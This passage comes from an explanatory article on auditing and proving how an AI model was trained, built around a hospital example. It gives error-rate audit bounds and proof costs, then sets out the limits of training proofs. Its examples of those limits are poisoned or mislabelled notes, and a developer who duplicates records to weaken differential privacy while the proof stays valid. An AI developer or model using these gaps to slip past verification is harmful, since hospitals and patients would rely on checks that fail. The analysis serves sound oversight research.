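Luck and colleagues calculate how many. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate and δ a safety margin. The auditor passes the model if its measured error rate is at most t + δ, and can then conclude that its true error rate is at most t + 2δ. The chance of wrongly passing a model with a higher rate is no more than:

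2e^(−2nδ²)

Here n is the number of test cases. The same limit applies to the chance of wrongly failing a model whose true error rate is at most t.

For a 94% success rate, t is 6%. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, the auditor would accept a measured error rate of up to 8% and conclude that the true rate was at most 10%. The chance of passing a model with a higher true error rate would be below 0.07%. With zkLLMPoT, proving 10,000 results one at a time would take about five to seven days, even for a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. Since the company's weights are public, the auditor could run the test without a proof.

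### What a perfect proof of training leaves open

Even if the company proves beyond doubt that it trained 3fa9d210 on b86d1f57 and obtained 7c1e04ab, the hospitals still don't know whether that dataset was good or legal to train on.

Akgül and colleagues' system can attach a source and a licence to every example. It can also prove that training followed a rule, such as a 5% limit on medical text. But the proof doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so a copied textbook with a free-licence label would count as free.

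The proof would also be valid if somebody had added poisoned notes to the dataset before the company committed to it, or if the notes contained honest mistakes. If a doctor had marked a dangerous drug combination as safe, the model would have learned that error even though the training followed the rules.

Differentially private training adds random noise to limit how much one person's record can influence the model. Luck and colleagues note, for example, that a developer can weaken this protection by including the same record several times. The proof remains valid because every training step still follows the rules. The researchers suggest that each person could sign their own record, and the proof could show that no two records have the same signer, but they haven't yet worked out how to do this efficiently.

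Even if hospitals signed their notes in a similar way, the signatures wouldn't prove that they had any right to share them.

Balan and colleagues found that existing systems couldn't fully verify data preparation, the stage in which the company removed the patients' names. The company could run its cleaning program in an enclave and have the processor sign the statement about that step. But if the program missed an unusual surname, the name would still be in the notes, and somebody would have to read them to find it.
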